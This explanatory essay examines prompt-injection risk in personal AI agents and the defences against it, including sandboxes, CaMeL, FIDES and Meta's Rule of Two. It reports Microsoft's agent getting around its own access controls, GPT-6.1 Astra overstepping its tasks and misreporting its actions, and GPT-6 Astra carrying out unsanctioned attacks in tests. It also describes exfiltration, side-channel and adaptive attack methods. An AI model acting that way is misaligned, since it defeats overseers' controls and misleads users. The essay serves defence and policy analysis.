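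| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode (OpenAI) | No live connection to the web | Fixed rules that turn off risky features | Deciding whether to use the mode |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A sandbox on the user's computer, or a virtual machine in the cloud | A network gateway; in automatic mode, a classifier | Choosing the mode; approving actions outside it |
| Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | A restricted environment around the model | Rules that the model cannot change | Setting the limits; less review of single actions |

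Google's agent works inside the Chrome browser, where the user may already be logged in to her bank and email. According to Google's December 2025 description of the design, a second model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. This model sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly, which makes it more independent than a classifier that reads the same words as the agent. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task and lets it click and type on only some of them, while the rest are read-only. These limits would make it hard to use the pale review to steer the agent from a shoe shop to the user's mailbox, although a task that needs both sites would weaken this protection.

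OpenAI has relied more on the user's attention. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its agent could work without access to the user's logged-in accounts, and on sensitive sites such as banks it paused unless the user was watching. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, is much stricter. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, and some features are turned off. A planted instruction can still mislead the model, but it can't make the model send a bank statement out through a live web request. The same restriction also prevents the agent from buying shoes for the user. OpenAI intended the mode for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security staff, and not for most users.

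Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software, so asking for approval before each step would interrupt the user constantly. A Fedora Magazine writer finds that approving every command "gets annoying really quickly". Anthropic's sandbox, released in October 2025, confines commands to certain folders and websites and lets Claude Code run freely within those limits. In March 2026, Anthropic added an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. This replaces a reviewer who is tired of approving commands, but who is also the only one who knows what she intended.

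Claude Code can also run in Anthropic's cloud. In *The box an agent runs in*, the software developer Adwankar describes looking around inside one such session. Adwankar found that the session had its own small virtual machine with its own kernel. Traffic left only through a gateway that could inspect it, and nothing could connect from outside. The program that operates the agent's tools was on a disk that the agent could not alter. Adwankar also found an access token stored on the machine, readable only by its administrator and replaced at every start. Meta keeps comparable tokens outside the agent's container, which should make them harder to steal.

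Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent looks after companies' online services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) presents the agent's design as a compromise. Human review made the agent safer but limited what it could do alone, while permanent credentials let it work alone at greater risk. Microsoft moved the controls out of the model and into the software environment around it.

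The mistakes that led to this change involved no attackers. In one early test, the agent's short-lived access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, expired. According to Microsoft, the agent then inspected its own source code, worked out how to request a new login, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the resulting tokens for later use. By completing the login, the researcher approved the step that let the agent get around its own controls. An instruction to respect the controls might not have stopped the agent, which was only trying to finish its job, but a barrier that kept it from issuing itself credentials would have.

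Microsoft also sells controls for agents that its customers build or buy. These can give each agent its own identity in a company's directory, so that administrators can see what the agent did and withdraw its access without locking out an employee. eWEEK also mentions permissions that change with an agent's risk, and tools for finding agents running on staff computers. These controls suit a company with a security department, but a shoe buyer has nobody to run them.

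Nvidia has published some evidence that one layer of protection can catch another's mistake. Its OpenShell software keeps agents in sandboxes and checks their outgoing requests against rules that the customer writes. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test in which agents spent about nine hours trying to get permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that would have given them that permission. OpenShell rejected the proposal because it was malformed, and the agents changed nothing. The result supports using layers, but it is a single case from a short test that Nvidia ran on its own product, and a correctly formatted proposal for the same permission might have gone through.

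### Release in stages

The makers' case also depends on learning from use. Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026, with their own inboxes and calendars. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta then had other AI agents attack it and offered selected researchers bounties for finding flaws. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says the company postponed the release by several months for more safety tests and security reviews (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On 8 September, Meta released Muse to adults in the United States and opened the bounty programme to everyone.

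The $300,000 login flaw shows why a company would want this order. Muse's test machines trusted any request that carried a certain label, because only a program on the same machine could add it. When Meta moved the system, a second program started adding the same label to requests from outside. A researcher used this to read Meta employees' conversations and access tokens. The same mistake after launch would have exposed customers. The fault was in ordinary software, so no improvement to the language model would have fixed it, and Meta's engineers had introduced it while changing something else. A company can't find all such faults before release if it keeps changing the product afterwards.

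Public use exposes the agent to mailboxes, websites and requests that staff would never have thought of. Meta runs all the virtual machines, so it can presumably fix a fault for every user at once, which the maker of a program on people's own computers often can't do. Both are reasons to release the agent rather than test it longer in the laboratory.

They don't show how fast the release should be. Muse gained users so quickly that any flaw the testers had missed could affect millions of people before anyone reported it. A company that wanted to learn from use with less risk could admit users more slowly, or let the agent read mail at first and make payments later. Meta limited the launch by country and age, but anyone who qualified could connect an inbox and have the agent buy things from the first day.

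### What the makers concede, and who bears the rest

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the first version of Muse Spark, the family of models behind Muse. It acknowledges that the model is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, and to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps revising an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules until it works. Meta adds that many competing models have the same weakness.

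Newer models still need supervision. Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges the model still makes errors in multi-step reasoning and recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions. Meta also promotes the model's ability to try other approaches when it meets an obstacle. Users will like this when a shop's website is broken, but an expired login is also an obstacle, and the agent in Microsoft's test got past one by trying another approach. Meta says it designed Muse Wonder to check with users before important actions, which should help as long as the model recognises which actions are important.

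The virtual machine keeps users apart from one another, but only company policy keeps Meta's staff out. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice-president at Meta, told Wired the company could technically look inside. Later this year, Meta plans to offer a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal, is designing it. Meta has promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but AI Central found no date for either. This encryption would protect the user's data from Meta, but not from an agent she has authorised to read it.

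Critics object that the user bears the consequences of all these admitted failures, though she had no part in the design. Meta first answers that she controls what Muse can access. This is a reasonable answer for choices she understands, such as whether an agent may send email on her behalf. But that control doesn't help her judge how often a classifier misses an attack, and Meta's launch statement doesn't give that rate.

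Zuckerberg replies that companies bear some of the risk too. According to ETV Bharat, he thinks they will be careful because they will face serious legal and financial consequences if their AI harms people. He also expects users to abandon systems that don't do what the users intended. He agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who argued that companies should release only products they are confident are safe and that the market will hold them to account.

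Meta has reason to take legal consequences seriously. Thirteen days before it launched Muse, it agreed to a $17 billion settlement with state attorneys general, who alleged that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children. But many states had to act together to get that settlement, and a woman whose agent has emailed one bank statement to a stranger is in a much weaker position. She may not find out for months, and may never be able to prove that Muse was the cause.

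According to the launch statement, purchases through Link come with some compensation: free cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible goods. These protections would help the woman who ended up with three pairs of shoes, but they apply to purchases and don't cover a leaked document or a deleted file.

Market pressure protects only people who can take their business elsewhere. Muse's users can do that once they know something has gone wrong. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list to somebody else's agent was never the maker's customer, so the maker could not lose that person's business.

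## The case for designs that rule attacks out

The comparison with payment cards works only while attacks succeed at a low, steady rate, and an attacker who can retry for almost nothing can raise his chances. If one planted instruction succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks fails with probability $p = 0.01$ on each attempt. The chance that it fails at least once is 63 percent over 100 attempts and more than 99 percent over 500. Sending 500 differently worded emails costs a spammer almost nothing.

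Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. Attackers succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate for a hundred would be 99 percent, but even at 63 percent, attacks that rarely worked on the first attempt were likely to work eventually.

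Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a 95 percent detection rate is "a failing grade" by the standards of web security. People who share his view want agents to be constrained by fixed rules in ordinary software that make certain harms impossible, whatever the language model does. Parameterised queries gave databases this kind of protection.

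### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it can access private data, read content that strangers can write, and send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An agent that lacks any one of the three may still misbehave, but a stranger can't use it to steal the data.

A misled agent can send stolen data out in many ways, such as writing an email, requesting a web address that contains the data, loading an image from such an address, or showing the user such a link to click. GitHub's official connector for agents supplied the whole trifecta by itself, because it could open private code, read bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed these attacks by blocking the route the data took out. They can't do that for a user who combines tools from several makers, so Willison tells users to avoid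 combining the three capabilities at all.

This advice is hard to follow with a personal agent. The shoe buyer's mailbox alone supplies two of the three, since it holds her private data and anyone can write to it. Any tool that sends something out adds the third.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published ten months before the company released Muse, turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

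- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The last property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. An attacker who planted an instruction to delete the buyer's mail would steal nothing, but Meta's rule would still cover the attack.

Meta's main example is an email assistant, which developers could make safer in three ways. They could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real mail, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously and needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

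Muse needs all three for almost any errand. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. Meta would have it ask for confirmation before any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. Meta would also limit its web requests to addresses from trusted sources and bar those the agent composed, since a composed address can carry stolen data.

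By that standard, once Muse has read a stranger's email or a web page, it should ask the user for approval before every action that changes something or sends something out. Muse doesn't ask when a standing permission or an earlier authorisation covers the action. In those cases it meets the standard only if the Sentinel, which checks its outgoing traffic, is reliable enough to replace the user's approval. Showing that would require evidence of how rarely the Sentinel lets a bad action through.

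Muse could also follow the rule by splitting the errand between two sessions. The first, with no way to send anything out, would read last year's receipt and show the buyer the brand and size. After she confirmed them, a new session without access to the mailbox would do the shopping. If that session read the hostile review, it would have no bank statement to leak, although she would still have to approve the payment. This would be safer but more work for her, and much of Muse's appeal is that a single agent handles the whole errand.

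Meta expected this difficulty. It wrote that some popular uses would not fit the rule well, such as background tasks where approval is disruptive or ineffective, and that it would research oversight agents to do the approving. It also warned that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes and fails if users confirm requests blindly.

### The Dual LLM pattern

The Rule of Two limits what an agent can do, but a developer can also keep hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

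Suppose a user requests a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, then another to summarize VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2, which it displays on the privileged model's command. The privileged model receives only the variable names, so an instruction planted in the email can't reach it. The controller can safely pass it some of the quarantined model's answers, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into them.

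Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model removes the protection. A hostile email could also insert a request to the user into the summary, such as to copy some scrambled text into a website, and that text might contain the user's private data.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind researchers later found another gap in the pattern and designed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains the gap using the researchers' example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

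The privileged model sees this request but not the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward all the user's mail to him. The quarantined model reads the line but has no tools. The privileged model never receives it, and the program has no step that forwards mail, so the attack fails.

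A cleverer attacker writes that Bob has a new address and gives the attacker's own address. The quarantined model returns this address in answer to a legitimate question. In the Dual LLM pattern, the document would go to the attacker even though the privileged model never read anything he wrote.

CaMeL deals with this by running the program in its own interpreter, the software that carries out each line. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, describes two of these labels. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "readers" records who may see it. When one value is derived from another, the labels carry over. The address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too.

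Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that checks the proposed action and the labels on its inputs. A policy for email might allow a message only if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted people. If Bob's real address is on the list, the interpreter sends the document without prompting her. If the notes contain the attacker's address, the policy blocks the email or prompts her to approve it. A stricter policy could also check that the recipient is allowed to read the document.

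The same method would stop both attacks on the shoe buyer. The hostile review could not add a step that searches her mail for a bank statement, because the privileged model would have written the program before the agent opened the review. Her bank balance would carry a label naming her as its only permitted reader, so a policy could stop the agent from entering it in the dishonest shop's "proof of funds" box.

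*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a "noninterference" theorem for designs like this. Roughly, changing the untrusted text cannot change the parts of the result marked as trusted. In the paper's email example, a planted instruction can't alter the subject or body of a message, while the recipient's address, which came from untrusted text, keeps its warning label.

### FIDES and the price of protection

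CaMeL's privileged model has to plan the task before seeing any of the data. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as most agents do. Once the model reads something untrusted, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted, and its policies then block consequential actions. To keep the model useful, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables and reveals only what the next decision requires.

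Suppose the user asks the agent to check her last three emails and add any meeting request to her calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no to whether they contain a request. The main model sees only that answer. If it is yes, the main model has the details stored in a variable and passes the variable to the calendar. A stranger can still invent a meeting, but because the main model sees only a one-word answer, he has almost no way to instruct it to send him a bank statement.

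Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The number of planted instructions that succeeded fell from 152 without protection to zero with FIDES and its policies. When they switched off the policy checks but left the variables in place, 21 succeeded, so the guarantee came from the policies' fixed rules.

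The FIDES paper also reports that FIDES's completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than that of a basic agent under the same policies. But those policies had halved the basic agent's completion rate. Averaged across the four kinds of account, an unprotected agent completed 84 percent of the tasks, the basic agent with policies 42 percent, and FIDES 50 percent. In banking, completion fell from 98.8 percent without protection to 52.5 percent with FIDES.

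Other designs have also made agents somewhat less useful. Progent checks each tool call against written rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan derived from the user's request and adds a model that looks for instructions that conflict with that request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with CaMeL and seven other defences.

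| Design | Language model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, during attacks | o3 | 84% | 77% | Narisetty and colleagues, from CaMeL's authors |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 46% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent, during attacks | Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 27% | Narisetty and colleagues |

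The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the models and test conditions differ. CaMeL seems to lose little usefulness here, but Ma and colleagues found that it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of their five models. The likely reason is that the result here comes from o3, a strong reasoning model, while they mostly used small, cheap models that are worse at writing a correct program without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL to lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. FIDES also improved with a better model. Its lead over the basic agent with policies grew from 8 points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1.

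These designs also need more computing. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and Progent called a language model about 15 times as often for each task. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text. A shopper might accept waiting a few extra minutes, but a vendor with ten million users would pay for all the extra calls.

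### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by Nvidia researchers, that benchmarks make these designs look more practical than they are. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. In everyday use, a missing program or a retired online service can break a fixed plan even without an attacker. The shoe errand might fail at checkout if the shop asks for a width that the plan didn't mention.

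Some requests let outside text determine everything the agent should do. In one AutoDojo example, the user asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list at a certain web address. She hasn't named any actions, so a system that takes its authority only from her words has no basis for deciding which ones to allow. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and DRIFT often allowed only reading tools for such requests, which keeps the attacker out but also stops the agent from completing the to-do list.

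*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), by eleven authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, accepts this loss. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on today's language models, so they recommend building agents that cannot perform arbitrary tasks. They apply their patterns to ten cases, from simple assistants for a computer's operating system to software engineering agents. A firm could follow this advice with an agent that only buys from shops that list sizes and prices in a standard form, but Muse's customers expect much more than that.

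Other researchers would let a little information through. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses one model that reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, and another that acts but never reads untrusted text. After each step, the reading model may send the acting model a short hint about what to do next, such as "choose a width" at the checkout. Hu and colleagues report that this kept agents useful on AgentDojo and in long programming tasks while preventing attacks.

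Twin Agent relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models currently need long texts, so a short hint shouldn't be able to carry one. It also runs a detector on every hint. These are good reasons to expect few successful attacks, but an attack is still possible because somebody may find a short instruction that works. The design therefore gives up part of the guarantee to recover some flexibility.

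Xiang and colleagues make a similar compromise. They would let the agent revise its plan and policies, and let a language model judge whether each revision is safe. The judge would see only a structured description of the proposed change, not the web page that led to it. A model with this narrow job should be easier to defend than one that must read anything and ignore every trick.

### Rules that someone has to write

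"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, acknowledges that users must specify security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that this makes him "deeply nervous", since he has trouble thinking through such rules himself. Someone using an agent to buy shoes is unlikely to do better. If the policies are too strict, she will go back to approving requests by reflex.

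The vendor could write most of the rules. Some are easy to write, such as never sending a password to anyone or never paying more than the user's limit. Others depend on what the user wants. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise "urgent" emails. Only the user knows which emails are urgent, so even a perfect model would have to ask.

Someone also has to decide which information to trust. Every later label depends on the first one, and Narisetty and colleagues find that none of the designs they surveyed specifies fully enough how to assign that first label. They report that FIDES, in its deployed form, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Most designs also trust whatever the user types, so an attacker can get past the labels by persuading a user to paste the attacker's text into a request. Progent has a language model write and update its rules, which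 saves people the work but gives attackers another model to mislead.

*CaMeLoT* would catch some badly made plans before they run by checking the whole program against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A rule could require that the agent never pays before the user has approved the price, or that every order eventually produces a receipt. The check proves only that the plan obeys the rules, so someone still has to think of the right ones.

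### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker doesn't have to break a policy if he can get what he wants from permitted actions. In the meeting example, he could change the name of the document instead of Bob's address. If Bob is allowed to read the document with that name, CaMeL may send it. A hostile shop could describe poor shoes as the right model, and the agent would buy them within the buyer's limit.

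Policies on actions also don't prevent misleading text. A planted instruction might make the quarantined model write that an email contains nothing important when it is a fraud warning from the user's bank. The agent takes no forbidden action, but the user misses the warning. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from the system's goals.

Information can also leak through side channels, meaning the way a program behaves rather than anything it sends. Suppose a program looks for a word in a private file, stops with an error if it finds the word, and otherwise visits the attacker's website. The attacker learns whether the word is in the file by watching for the visit. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper demonstrated two such leaks in CaMeL itself. Stealing a whole bank statement this way would be slow, but stealing a one-time passcode would be faster because it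 has only a few digits.

Adding a second agent can create a new route for attacks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker could plant an instruction in a database that a CaMeL agent reads. The agent's quarantined model handles the instruction safely, but if the agent sends the result to another agent as a request, that agent's planner may treat it as something its user wanted. Willison warned in 2023 against passing one model's output to another in this way. Developers could fix the problem by keeping the data's labels attached when agents exchange messages. That would be difficult if the agents came from different companies, as a shopper's agent and a shop's agent might.

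### Adaptive tests

Most early results for these designs came from fixed sets of attacks that were not written to beat them. Filters and trained models had also looked strong on fixed tests until attackers adapted to those defences.

AutoDojo, released in June 2026, addresses this by having a language model rewrite the planted text. The model is shown which earlier versions worked, guesses what sort of defence is present and writes a new version. This is repeated six times for each target. The only feedback is how often an attack succeeds, which a real attacker could measure by counting the payments that arrive in his account. The same text also has to work on agents that are handling different requests.

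Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against one filter, PIGuard, from zero to 28.0 percent on GPT-4o-mini. Against DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement, the rate rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent. Progent allowed 7.7 percent of the attacks, but adapting them gave the attacker no clear advantage over the fixed set. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording can't defeat CaMeL or ROPE, another design that tracks where information comes from, as long as their policies are correct. Several of these researchers also designed ROPE, so they have an interest in the result, but their explanation follows from how the designs work.

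Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit the language model that writes Progent's rules. They disguised harmful actions as necessary steps the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add them to the permitted list. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and with the disguise the rate fell to 2.6 percent. They suspect that the agent was also less likely to obey the gentler wording. They used one small model and one style of attack, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

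*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much worse result. It adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands into a computer, and tested each defence with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, it could not distinguish the success rate of attacks with the defence from the rate without it. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model. The result may be because a single typed command can read a file, change it and send it somewhere, so a rule about commands controls much less than a rule about a tool that only sends email. Muse runs programs it writes itself, so adding these protections to Muse might run into the same problem.

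None of these tests measures how well the designs would hold up against an expert who knows the exact policy and looks for harm that it permits. The attacker in AutoDojo doesn't know which defence is in place, and Narisetty and colleagues say the next attack to try is one that uses only authorised actions. An expert who knew the policy would attack the shoe buyer's agent by opening a shop, listing shoes in her size at $119 and waiting for the agent to pay, instead of asking for her bank statement.

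## The case for withholding authority until protection is shown

An agent that can only suggest shoes cannot pay a dishonest shop $119. The shop might still fool the buyer, but she would have to look at the page and enter her card number herself. Some security agencies, analysts and privacy advocates would therefore give an agent little authority at first and add more only after somebody has shown that its maker protects it well enough.

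Suppose an agent goes wrong on an errand with probability $p$, and the worst it can then do costs $H$. The expected loss on that errand is at most

$$L = p \times H$$

Much security spending aims to lower $p$, the probability that the defences fail, which is hard to measure because it changes whenever an attacker finds a new wording. $H$, the loss if they fail, depends on the accounts and powers the user has given the agent, which she can list. If the agent's card has a $120 limit, bad payments can cost her at most $120 even if every defence fails. With a $5,000 limit, the defences would have to fail about 42 times less often to keep the expected loss the same, and she could not check whether they did.

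### What the security agencies advise

David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so he would limit what the model can do. He also fears that as firms build language models into most of their applications, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but few of them had protection. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

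He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The reviewer on the shoe page cannot open the buyer's mailbox, so an agent that had read his review could not open it either. The rule is stricter than it looks. A shop cannot charge a card without the owner's consent, so an agent that had read the shop's page would have to leave the payment to the buyer.

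The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give organisations similar advice in joint guidance that CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Organisations should then expand the agent's access and autonomy in phases, testing continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw them. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. They should also stop an agent with permission for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself, as the shoe buyer's agent did when it applied for a store card.

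Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the partners, gave a blunter test in a post that New Business republished. It said an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, singled out that line from the NCSC's advice. Few consumers could meet this test on their own. The shoe buyer can read Muse's record of its actions, but she cannot see the reasons for them, and she relies on Meta to contain the agent.

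The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should first work out how much autonomy a system needs. They should not rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent product, and should be able to halt the agent immediately. The NCSC is still writing its formal guidance.

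### Keeping agents out altogether

Gartner went further in its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. It advised companies to block AI browsers until they can manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. These browsers, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, contain an agent that can click and type on websites where the user is logged in.

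Only two of the five risks the magazine lists require an attacker, who either plants instructions or uses a phishing site to trick the browser into giving up credentials. In the other three, the agent reasons badly and takes a wrong action, makes an expensive mistake in a company purchase, or completes an employee's security training for him. Even perfect protection against prompt injection would not prevent those three.

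Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, objects to the access that agents need. At SXSW in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, books tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need the user's browser, card, calendar and messages, which she compared to root permission over the whole device. She also expected the data to go to a company's servers, because a model powerful enough for the job would not run on a phone. Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and an agent that reads them for one person exposes the others' messages too.

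Muse handles whatever mail and files its user connects, though it does not have that kind of control over a phone. Stopping every attack would not answer Whittaker's objection, because the user's data would still pass through the maker's servers.

### Amazon's block on Muse

A shop can withhold authority that its customer has already granted. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported, twelve days after Muse's launch, that Amazon had barred the agent from shopping on its site. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse away, and Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*. Customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon began to see a warning that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions of use.

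Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's complaints that Meta did not ask permission, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also objects that Muse can open account pages and order histories on a user's instruction without Amazon's knowledge. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes a statement in which Amazon calls it "fairly straightforward" that outside shopping applications should operate openly and respect a company's decision about whether to take part.

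Both outlets take Meta's side of the dispute from its launch statements about passwords and approval prompts. The companies agree that Meta's product stores credentials. Amazon objects to this, while Meta says the model cannot read them, which Amazon cannot easily check from outside. Neither outlet quotes Meta addressing the complaint that Muse does not identify itself. That complaint matters because a shop that cannot recognise an agent cannot give it narrower permissions than a person.

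Amazon's reported reasons concern what Muse could do, and they do not include any case of a customer losing money through it. The law is unsettled. Amazon has also acted against Perplexity's Comet, and a recent court ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law, though the company may still be able to sue for breach of its terms of service. Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta and declined to comment on possible legal action.

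### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has withheld an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and in its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

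The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which is stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A persistent agent might get the shoe buyer past a broken checkout page, but it might also apply for the store card.

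OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model used its authority, which is what vendors should do under this view. But outsiders cannot easily judge the decision, because OpenAI both set and applied the standard, and press accounts include neither the standard nor how often the model overstepped.

OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor to GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Still, someone who held this view strictly would want OpenAI to apply its new standard to GPT-6 Astra too.

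### What proof each level of authority would need

Firms can give an agent authority in steps. Besides the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, two other bodies have published guidance that could govern those steps. The American standards agency NIST, in its "zero trust" guidance, recommends granting access separately for each session, with only the privileges the task needs. Its AI Risk Management Framework says that where a system's risks are unacceptable, development and deployment should stop until people can manage them. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI asks organisations to consider whether an agent can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible, and recommends human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

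The table applies these bodies' principles to the shoe errand, but none of the bodies sets out the four levels below or asks for exactly this proof.

| Authority | Example | Proof needed first | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Finding last year's receipt | The agent can open only the messages it needs and cannot send anything out | NIST on least privilege |
| Draft | Filling the basket and stopping | The agent cannot pay or send, whatever it reads, and the user sees exactly what she would be approving | Australian Signals Directorate on control points outside the agent |
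| Act reversibly | Placing an order that the buyer can cancel | Someone has tested the way to undo each action; the agent cannot alter the log; errors are rare, including under adaptive attack | Australian Signals Directorate on rollback and logs; Singapore on reversibility |
| Act irreversibly | Sending a document or making a final payment | All of the above, plus an independent review, a cap on losses where possible, and a person's approval of each action | Australian Signals Directorate and Singapore on human approval; NIST on stopping when risks are unacceptable |

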